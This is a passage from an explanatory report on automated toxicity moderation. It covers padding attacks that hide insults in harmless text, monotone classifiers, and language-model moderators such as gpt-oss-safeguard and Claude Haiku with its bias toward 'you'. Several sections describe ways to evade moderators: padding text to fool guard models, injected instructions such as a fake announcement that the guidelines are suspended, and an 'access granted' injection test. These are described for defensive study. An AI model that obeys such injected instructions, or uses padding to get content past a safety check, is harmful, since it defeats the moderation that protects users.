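| Grouped by word type | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.89 |
| Cut into halves | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 | 0.15 |

Sorting the words by type worked because nearly all the added words went into the legitimate group, leaving the spam group almost unchanged. Cutting emails in half worked only while one half remained mostly spam. Once the padding reached both halves, each contained many legitimate words. Recall fell further, to 0.506, when Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the words through the message instead of adding them at the end.

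A toxicity classifier that scores sentences separately can also be misled by added text if the text is inside the sentence. It would catch "You are an idiot" followed by a paragraph on gardening, but it might miss "You, and I say this as someone who loves roses, long walks and old churches, are an idiot".

Sorting by word type resists scattered padding but, like a keyword rule, cannot distinguish an insult from a report of one. It is also weaker against a well-informed opponent. When Jorgensen and colleagues added every legitimate word that the filter was known to use, its recall fell to 0.743, compared with less than 0.06 for ordinary logistic regression. They considered all the filters defeated in that extreme case.

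### The cost of scoring every passage

A classifier that judges each passage separately has more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless text of *n* passages is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is 9.6% for ten passages, 39.5% for fifty and 63.4% for a hundred. Among 1,000 fifty-passage posts, 80 of which contain a toxic passage, the classifier would wrongly flag about 363 of the 920 harmless posts. Even if it caught all 80 toxic ones, only 18% of its flags would be correct.

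To keep the false-positive rate for the whole text at 1%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one passage in 5,000 (0.02%). That would require a much higher threshold, so the classifier would miss more real insults. In practice, the errors are not independent. A harmless post that discusses racism may contain several sentences that confuse the classifier, while a post about cooking contains none. This clustering lowers the share of texts with at least one false flag, but it concentrates the flags on particular subjects.

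Real error rates can be far above 1%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, had three small language models from 2024 classify sentences one at a time. On Wikipedia comments, the models flagged 94% to 98% of the toxic sentences, but only 28% to 47% of the sentences they flagged were toxic. These figures imply that the most precise model, Qwen-2.5, wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless sentences. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in about half of harmless five-sentence messages.

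They also gave the models numbered lists of sentences, up to 6,000 tokens long, and asked which sentences were toxic. In detailed results for LLaMA-3, the model found fewer of the toxic sentences than when it judged them individually, but the share of sentences it flagged was closer to the true share. On collections of hate speech and offensive language, the lists gave slightly better overall results when 5% or 10% of the sentences were harmful, but judging sentences individually worked better when 25% or more were harmful.

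The sentences in each list came from unrelated posts, so the improvement cannot have come from understanding a conversation. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps the model flag closer to the right number of sentences, but doesn't help it identify which ones to flag. A site could get part of this benefit more easily by raising its threshold for single sentences.

### Scores that can never fall

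A monotone classifier guarantees that adding text never lowers a message's score. If *f* is the score, *S* the original content and *A* anything added to it, then

*f*(*S* and *A*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

One way to get this guarantee is to use features that additions can never decrease, such as the number of insults, and never give a feature a negative weight. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) shows that this method protects against additions. It also proves that any classifier robust to a given set of attacks can be rewritten as a monotone one on suitably processed features. Other ways of getting the same guarantee therefore have the same drawbacks as monotonicity.

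The best evidence on those drawbacks comes from research on programs that detect malicious software. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studied 224,965 Android apps, using detectors that represent an app as a set of strings, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker hides a malicious app by adding code from harmless ones, much as someone might pad an insult with harmless text. In the strongest attack, the attacker knew the detector's weights and could add up to 100 pieces of code. The last column of the table gives this attack's success rate on malicious apps that the detector had caught before the attack.

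| Detector | F1 without attack | Caught apps that the attack hid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, which sums the evidence | 0.375 | 100% |
| Maximum, unrestricted final step | 0.481 | 96.5% |
| Maximum, monotone final step | 0.384 | 0% |
| MonoGBT, an earlier monotone design | 0.239 | 0% |

The second detector was still vulnerable to additions because it took the maximum of each internal feature, not of the final scores. Additions could not lower any feature, but the attack raised features that counted as evidence that an app was harmless. The third detector prevented this by allowing no negative weights in the final step.

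The guarantee lowered the detector's F1 by a fifth, because the detector could no longer use evidence that an app was harmless. Jorgensen and colleagues saw a similar loss when they kept only the words typical of spam. Added words then had no effect, but recall never exceeded 0.757. The loss matters less when attacks are common. In another test by Herzog and colleagues, the attacker modified every malicious app, and the detectors kept learning from newly labelled apps, including modified ones. The unrestricted detector's F1 fell to 0.367, while the monotone detector's stayed at 0.384.

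The guarantee also covers only additions. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) found that monotone classifiers gave the strongest protection against insertions, but networks trained against both insertions and deletions held up better when the attacker could make any change. Spelling "idiot" as "id1ot" in a comment removes a word that the classifier recognizes, so its score can fall.

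Adding a permission to an app doesn't change the meaning of its other permissions, but adding "not" to "You are an idiot" reverses the sentence's meaning. A classifier that is monotone in individual words must still score "You are not an idiot" at least as high as the insult. Scoring whole sentences and taking the maximum avoids this, because the model can take the negation into account when it scores the sentence. But then only adding complete sentences is guaranteed not to lower the score, so the guarantee doesn't cover the gardening enthusiast's insult.

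### When added words change the act

A classifier whose score never falls when someone adds text cannot flag an insult and also pass a report that quotes it. If it flags "You are an idiot", it must also flag "'You are an idiot,' he told her, and that was cruel". If a classifier flags the insult but passes the report, some added words do lower its score, and an abusive writer can look for words that have that effect.

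The better choice for a site depends on what people post there. In an invented example, 1,000 messages each contain an insulting passage. Of these, 200 report or condemn the insult, 750 are plain abuse and 50 are padded abuse. A classifier that uses the maximum rule and recognizes every insult makes 200 errors, because it flags all the messages that report or condemn one. Suppose a classifier that reads the whole text also catches all the plain abuse, but wrongly flags 20% of the messages that report or condemn an insult and misses 60% of the padded abuse. It makes 40 + 30 = 70 errors. If abusive users learn to pad their messages and 300 of the 800 abusive messages are padded, the whole-text classifier makes 40 + 180 = 220 errors, and the maximum rule becomes the better choice.

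The errors also affect different people. False positives harm people who report abuse or respond to it, and classifiers already perform poorly on counterspeech. Missing toxic text padded with harmless text mostly helps people who try to evade moderation.

Some moderation policies deliberately ignore context. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) instructs a language model to judge only literal wording, and adds that "humor, irony, self-deprecation, or memes don't excuse harmful language". Such a policy is simple to apply and hard to evade by adding friendly text, but it would also remove banter among friends and among drag queens. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) instead treats surface expression, harmful orientation and neutral reporting as separate criteria. A site that recorded these separately could decide whether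 neutral reporting excuses an explicit phrase.

One compromise is to let added words lower the score only if they relate to the insult. In a reported insult, the words "he told her, and that was cruel" would count because they show who spoke it and that the writer condemns it, whereas a sentence about the weather would not. This rule would defeat random padding, but it might not stop a writer who imitates a report, as in "Someone ought to call you an idiot, though that would be cruel." Only a reader or model that understands the whole sentence can judge whether such wording is sincere.

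### Finding the worst passage, then reading around it

A two-step design is meant to apply this compromise. A fast classifier first scores each passage alone and flags any that might be toxic. Padding elsewhere in the message cannot lower these scores. A more capable model then reads each flagged passage with the text around it and decides whether the writer is using the words or only reporting them.

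The second step can also remove most of the false flags that come from scoring many passages. Suppose the first step wrongly picks 1% of harmless passages and the second clears nine out of ten of those. The error rate per passage falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a false flag in a fifty-passage text falls from 39.5% to 4.9%, again assuming independent errors. The slower model reads, on average, only one passage for every two such texts. But the second step also makes the system miss more abuse. If the first step finds 95% of toxic passages and the second upholds 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

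Padding can cause errors again in the second step if the model reads too much of it. Chen and colleagues tested two remedies for the effect of long neutral text on guard models. With the full text, six models caught 47.8% of unsafe texts on average. When the researchers hid everything except the harmful passage, the models caught 70.2%. When they instead left the neutral text in place and multiplied by eight the attention that certain parts of the network gave to the harmful passage, the rate rose by only 6.4 percentage points.

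These results suggest that the second step should receive a few neighbouring sentences rather than the whole message with the passage marked. The evidence is indirect, because changing a network's attention is different from telling a model which passage to examine. The models also answered "unsafe" 24% of the time when only neutral text of the same length as the harmful passage was left visible, so some of the 70.2% may reflect a tendency to flag any text, or a side effect of hiding the rest.

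Chen and colleagues also tested a practical version of the first step that cuts the text into chunks and checks each one separately. Across five collections of tests, it improved the six models' average results by 22%, compared with 13% for a method that sharpens their attention. Neither method required retraining the models.

A system can score well on these tests by ignoring the text around a harmful passage. In the controlled experiments, that text was neutral and came from Wikipedia, so it never excused the passage. In tests of counterspeech, such as the experiment that gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, a system scores better by considering the surrounding words, but these tests use short texts without padding. A system could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. To test the two-step design, researchers would need to present the same insult alone, among irrelevant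 sentences, in a sincere report and in a false one. They would also need a padded version of the sincere report, because irrelevant text could hide the words that excuse the insult as easily as the insult itself.

The words that excuse an insult are sometimes in another person's comment, as with the reply "You idiot" to a moderator's question. In such cases, the second step can clear the message only if the model is also given the other person's comment.

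## Do language models that read instructions and conversations judge better?

A site can give a language model the moderator's question along with the reply "You idiot", and tell it that the rules permit repeating an insult on request. The model needs no labelled examples of such replies. Most of the classifiers described so far had neither the conversation nor the rule, so supplying both could fix many of their errors. But language models also rely on misleading cues, and in one large test both the parent comment and an extra instruction made the resulting errors worse.

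### A policy, a message and a verdict

The site combines everything into one text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) writes the input as

task instruction + policy + content

The content given to the language model can include the thread. The model assigns a probability to each label that the policy defines, such as "violation", and the site acts if that probability passes a threshold. Sites use thresholds with ordinary classifiers too, but those classifiers are not given the policy, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). They infer the rule from thousands of examples that people have labeled under the policy, so changing the rule requires retraining. With a language model, a moderator can change the rule by editing a sentence in the policy.

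OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models, for this purpose. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and short examples of borderline cases. It advises against words like "generally" and suggests stating which rule applies when two conflict. To give an invented example, a forum's policy might say: "Flag insults aimed at a person. Do not flag a message that repeats an insult to report it, condemn it or answer a question about it."

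A classifier trained on labels from raters who saw only the text can learn at best how often people object to that text in isolation. A language model doesn't have this limit, because it has learned from other text how people use sarcasm, quotation and rebuke. Given the thread, it could judge "Nice work, as always" by the earlier messages, even if nobody had ever labelled that reply in context.

### Purposes that nobody can check

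The thread may not reveal who the speaker is. The prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* has a slot for account information, so site operators can include what they know about the speaker, but most don't know whether someone who uses a slur belongs to the group it targets.

The model also cannot verify a writer's stated purpose. A playwright and a harasser could post the same page of abuse, beginning with "Here is a speech from my play". *GMP* (2026), a set of moderation tests with changing rules, includes content introduced as a screenplay about online toxicity. Other texts in the set are attempts to control the model, such as a false announcement that the moderation guidelines are suspended.

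Training can teach a model to ignore instructions inside the message it is judging, but current models still sometimes follow them. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard goes in a "system" message and the content to judge in a "user" message. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the user message is written to make the model say "access granted" against the system message's instructions. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general-purpose models from which OpenAI built them. OpenAI considers this less important for gpt-oss-safeguard because the public is not meant to chat with it. But the public writes the messages it classifies, so an abusive user has the same opportunity to insert instructions.

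A model can't distinguish the playwright from the harasser when their messages are identical, however it is trained. If the policy accepts a stated purpose, abusers can copy the sentence that states it, and if the policy ignores the purpose, the site will remove real scripts. A site can reduce the problem by basing exceptions on facts in its own records. It could allow a quoted insult if a moderator had asked for it, since a user can't easily fake a moderator's request. It could also allow a violent speech in a forum for writers, provided that the speech doesn't name another member.

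### Haiku and the word "you"

In their study of news comments, Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the same four-option question that the Civil Comments raters had answered. Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments in about 271,000 reply threads. It rated 22.3% of them toxic or very toxic, whereas a majority of raters did so for 7.6%. Many of its false positives addressed someone as "you".

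The table covers only comments that most raters considered harmless. The single rater is one person judged against the majority of the others. Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, labelled a 5% sample. Detoxify is a conventional toxicity classifier, set to flag as many comments as the raters did.

| Who or what flagged the comment | Flagged, no "you" | Flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Single rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
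| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |

The counts include related words such as "your" and "yourself". Longer comments contain more of them, but the pattern also held among comments of similar length.

This bias makes conversations seem to grow more toxic as they go on, because people say "you" more often in replies. Among the harmless comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. The share of comments that the raters judged toxic fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, while the share that Haiku judged toxic rose by 0.93 points. When Yue and Vance compared comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference between the two trends disappeared.

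Comments that say "you" may also contain more questions and disagreement, so Yue and Vance tested the effect of the word itself. In the 5% sample, they replaced "you" with "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments that addressed someone, and changed related words to match. This removed 67% of the false rise. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Changing "they" to "you" raised the share of harmless deep replies that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

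The false rise grew by 0.26 points per level when the prompt said that addressing someone directly is not toxic by itself, and by 0.83 points when Haiku reasoned at length before answering. Adding eight labelled examples brought Haiku's answers slightly closer to the raters' overall but increased the false rise by 0.29 points.

Showing Haiku the parent comment also increased the false rise among replies, from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. The pronouns now explained less of it. When the reply or its parent addressed someone, rewriting both comments removed only 25% of the false rise, so Haiku was also responding to something else in these exchanges.

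Seeing the parent comment also had opposite effects on people and on Haiku. Yue and Vance used the replies that Xenos and colleagues had shown to new raters along with the parent comment. When people judged the replies alone, they were about 2.5 times as likely to rate a reply toxic if its parent was toxic than if its parent was harmless. The ratio rose to 3.4 when raters saw the parent, while Haiku's fell from about 1.5 to 1.2 when it was given the parent.

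Older classifiers can share the bias. Ravuru and Srivastava found that frequent use of "you" was among the patterns that raised BERT's scores. Yue and Vance also compared seven language models, each set to flag about as many comments as the raters did. All seven were more likely to flag a harmless comment if it said "you" a lot. Their false-positive rates were 3.3 to 5.1 times as high for comments with at least four such words as for comments with none. The ratio for Detoxify was 3.2. The form of the question also affected Haiku's bias. When Haiku instead rated comments from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition of toxicity, and Yue and Vance flagged only the top 7.5%, its trend exceeded the raters' by 0.39 points per level, about a third as much as before. Flagging fewer comments explains only a small part of this drop, because the excess was still just 0.51 points when they flagged the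 top 20%, which is close to the share Haiku originally flagged.

### Why good agreement can hide the pattern

Developers usually check a language model by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. This rate shows how many errors the model makes but not which comments it gets wrong. The following comparison extends an example from Yue and Vance. Suppose each level of a conversation, from the opening comment to the sixth reply, has the same number of comments, and 10% of the comments at each level are toxic.

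| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless opening comments flagged | 8% | 5% |
| Harmless replies flagged, sixth level | 8% | 11% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Apparent rise in toxicity per level | 0 | 0.9 points |

Model B's false-positive rate rises by one percentage point per level, but its average is 8%, the same as Model A's. The two models make equal numbers of each kind of error, so any measure based on those totals is the same for both. But a researcher who used Model B would conclude that conversations become more toxic as they go on.

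Yue and Vance prove that the trend a model reports has two parts:

reported trend = (*t* − *f*) × true trend + trend in the errors

Here *t* is the share of toxic comments that the model flags and *f* is the share of harmless ones. For Haiku, *t* is 0.651 and *f* is 0.188, so the first part is 0.463 × −0.12, or about −0.06 points per level. If Haiku's errors had been equally common at every level, the reported trend would have been a slight fall. The other 0.99 points came from errors that became more common deeper in the thread, nearly all of them false positives. A standard correction divides the reported trend by *t* − *f*, but this works only if errors are equally common at every level. Here it would make Haiku's estimate worse, raising it from 0.93 to about 2.0.

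Such errors are possible even when agreement is very high. A model that flagged as many comments as the raters and had a kappa of 0.9 could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Haiku's kappa was only 0.25, compared with 0.43 for a single rater, so an ordinary check would have shown that it was a poor substitute for the raters, but not which comments it misjudged. Choosing the model with the better agreement doesn't guarantee a better trend either. Haiku's 0–100 ratings agreed with the raters more closely than the answers from Google's Gemma did (0.31 against 0.26), but they showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's answers, like the raters', showed it falling.

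### Could the raters have been wrong?

The reference labels came from people who saw each comment alone, and some of the labels are doubtful. For example, Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic but most people would probably consider rude. Changing "you" to "they" in such a comment may make it less toxic, since insulting someone directly is more likely to drive them away than insulting a stranger. Nobody judged the rewritten comments, so Haiku may have been right to stop flagging some of them.

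Raters who saw the parent comment did not find the rise either. In the sample from Xenos and colleagues, which covers 9,903 of the replies, the toxic share fell by 0.13 points per level. The toxic share in Haiku's labels, also made with the parent visible, rose by 1.92 points. This is evidence against the objection that the original raters missed hostility that only the conversation reveals. However, the new raters called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, or about 120, so their labels could miss a gradual increase in milder rudeness.

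Yue and Vance looked for such an increase among comments that most raters had called harmless. The share in which at least one rater had marked an insult hardly changed with depth, but the share that the site's moderators had rejected rose by 0.25 points per level, about a quarter as much as Haiku's false positives. Some of what Haiku detected may therefore have been real, but most of it probably wasn't, because the effect of "you" was just as strong among comments in which no rater had marked anything. Haiku flagged 8% of those comments that didn't contain the word and 43% of those that used it at least four times.

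Haiku also over-flags "you" when measured against labels made in context on other sites, though by less. Annotators for the Contextual Abuse Dataset read the whole Reddit thread, and Haiku answered a question about abuse that matched their task. It flagged harmless posts containing "you" 5.4 points more often than other harmless posts, compared with 16.9 points on the news comments. Haiku also didn't exaggerate the rise in abuse with depth on Reddit, which was 0.41 points per level according to the annotators and 0.12 according to Haiku. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other party, a "you" made no difference to its false-positive rate. The tendency to over-flag "you" is therefore common across forums, but the large false rise with depth may occur mostly on news comments and similar sites.

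### Following a site's own rules

Language models get their best results on tasks with clear written categories. Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, classified about 20 million messages from the live-streaming site Twitch. They gave Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, Twitch's definitions of harassment, discrimination, sexual content and profanity, along with the preceding ten seconds of chat. On a separate collection of 5,000 English messages, Phi-4 had an F1 of 0.945, slightly higher than the 0.923 of a RoBERTa classifier trained for the task, although the researchers gave Phi-4 no labelled examples.

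Three game researchers then judged 100 of the Twitch messages with the same ten seconds of context. Their average kappa was 0.53 with the model and 0.55 with each other. That is encouraging, but only 50 of the 100 were messages that the model had not flagged. If 1% of all the unflagged messages were toxic, the model would have missed nearly 200,000, yet a sample of 50 would more likely than not contain none of them. The team also didn't run the model without the ten seconds of chat, and the 5,000 test messages had no context, so neither result shows whether the conversation helped.

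Rules specific to one community are harder for language models to enforce. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that instruction-following models were only moderately accurate at enforcing Reddit communities' rules, and performed poorly on those that went beyond near-universal bans on incivility and hate speech. Some failures may have occurred because the written rules were incomplete, since moderators often follow unwritten norms as well.

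A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model follows the policy it is given, because the model may rely instead on a general sense of what is harmful that it learned in training. If that general sense agrees with a site's policy on 90% of test messages, a model that ignored the policy would score 90% but be wrong on every message where the two differ. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, warns that evaluations of the same model can reach different conclusions because they confuse the ability to follow a policy with the ability to recognize harm in general. A better test would have the model judge the same messages under two policies, one that permits friendly swearing and one that forbids it, and check that only the verdicts on friendly swearing change.

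OpenAI's internal test comes closer to this. It gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from, so training for the task helped. Requiring every verdict to be right lowers the scores. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A written policy is most useful when a site's rules change or the site has few examples.

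For counterspeech and veiled hostility, the best evidence is still the experiment in which Gligorić and colleagues taught GPT-4 the use-mention distinction, and Sabadin and colleagues' test of guard models on hate without slurs. Both studies used isolated texts, so they show that language models can extract more meaning from the words, but not how well the models use a real conversation thread.

### Cost and consistency

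Fuchs and colleagues first set aside the 14% of chat messages that were obviously harmless or came from known bots. Processing the rest took about 306 hours on four professional graphics cards, or roughly 16 messages a second. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, or about 5,800 a second. Matching that rate with the same set-up would take about 1,500 cards, and more for news comments, which are usually longer than chat messages.

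Models that reason before answering cost more to run. OpenAI has used as much as 16% of the total computing power for some recent launches on safety reasoning. To save money, it uses small classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant and sends only that to the slower model. This resembles the two-step design for padded messages and has the same weakness, because a message that the small classifiers miss never reaches the slower model.

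Repeated answers from the same model are fairly stable. When Yue and Vance had Haiku label the 5% sample again in a later batch, 2.4% of its flags changed. Changes in the prompt's wording can matter more. *The Gray Area* (2026) gave six models a Reddit community's description and rules along with a comment, and asked in eleven ways whether to approve or remove it. Larger models were less sensitive to the wording. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.073 for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 0.032 for one with 32 billion. A site should still test a reworded policy on old cases before using it. The models in that study did not receive the thread, so a moderator's decision could depend on something missing from the models' input.

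### Explanations and appeals

Some of these models can name the rule that a message broke and give a reason. This could help users appeal, whereas Perspective returned only a number. But the explanation may not describe how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including statements that do not reflect the policy it was given.

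Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to handing moderation over to language models even if accuracy improves. Volunteer moderators discuss hard cases, and those discussions change their community's norms. If a model decides the cases, the volunteers lose practice and the community may start to write rules that suit the model. A commercial model also has instructions from its developer that take priority over the site's. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot be held responsible for a mistake.

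That would be hard to apply to every message on a large site, where automatic classifiers already make most first decisions. It is easier to apply to bans and appeals, which are fewer and affect people more. A person hearing an appeal can also ask about the writer's purpose and check the answer, which a model reading the message cannot do.

### What replaces Perspective

Jigsaw stopped accepting new Perspective users in February 2026. Its closure notice mentions tools inspired by Perspective but does not recommend one. Many sites will probably move to general language models. Discourse, a forum software company, had a Perspective plugin that could warn users before they posted and flag comments for moderators. On its support forum, the company now directs people to an AI plugin that sorts posts according to each community's instructions. One forum owner complained that Google's Gemini Flash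 2.0 was not good enough for their community and was told to try a newer version.

Other sites can download a model made for moderation. ROOST, an organization that promotes open safety tools, hosts a community around several of them and shares sample policies. According to Ponak, most of the open models released or added to this community in 2026 accept a custom policy. The table compares four models, using figures from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* and Ponak. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for any one piece of text, and their number largely determines its speed.

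| Model | Developer | Parameters (active) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion (5.1 billion) | Reasoning, then a verdict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 21 billion (3.6 billion) | Reasoning, then a verdict |
| CoPE-B-A4B | Zentropi | 25.2 billion (3.8 billion) | Yes or no |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion (all) | Probability of yes |

Shieldstral turns each rule into a question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" It is small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matches or beats much larger models with fixed categories, and Ponak gives its average F1 on text safety tests as 0.849. In ROOST's trials, it worked better with detailed policies than with short ones. The probability it produces is also the closest substitute for a Perspective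 score, but a site can't carry over its old threshold, because a 0.7 from Shieldstral doesn't mean the same as a 0.7 from Perspective.

Researchers can keep the exact version of a downloadable model they used and rerun it years later, but they still need human labels to find out where it is wrong. For example, if a model flags 220 of 1,000 comments, people can then judge a random sample of 100. If they call 8 of those toxic and the model flagged 22 of the same 100, the model overcounted by 14 in the sample. That suggests it overcounted by about 140 overall, so the corrected estimate is about 80 toxic comments.

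Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, applies the same correction to trends. It has people label more of the comments that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict, then weights each label to correct for the uneven sampling. The estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the model is. With 1,000 human labels, the typical margin of error was 0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels it was 0.16, too wide to distinguish the raters' slight fall of 0.12 from no change.
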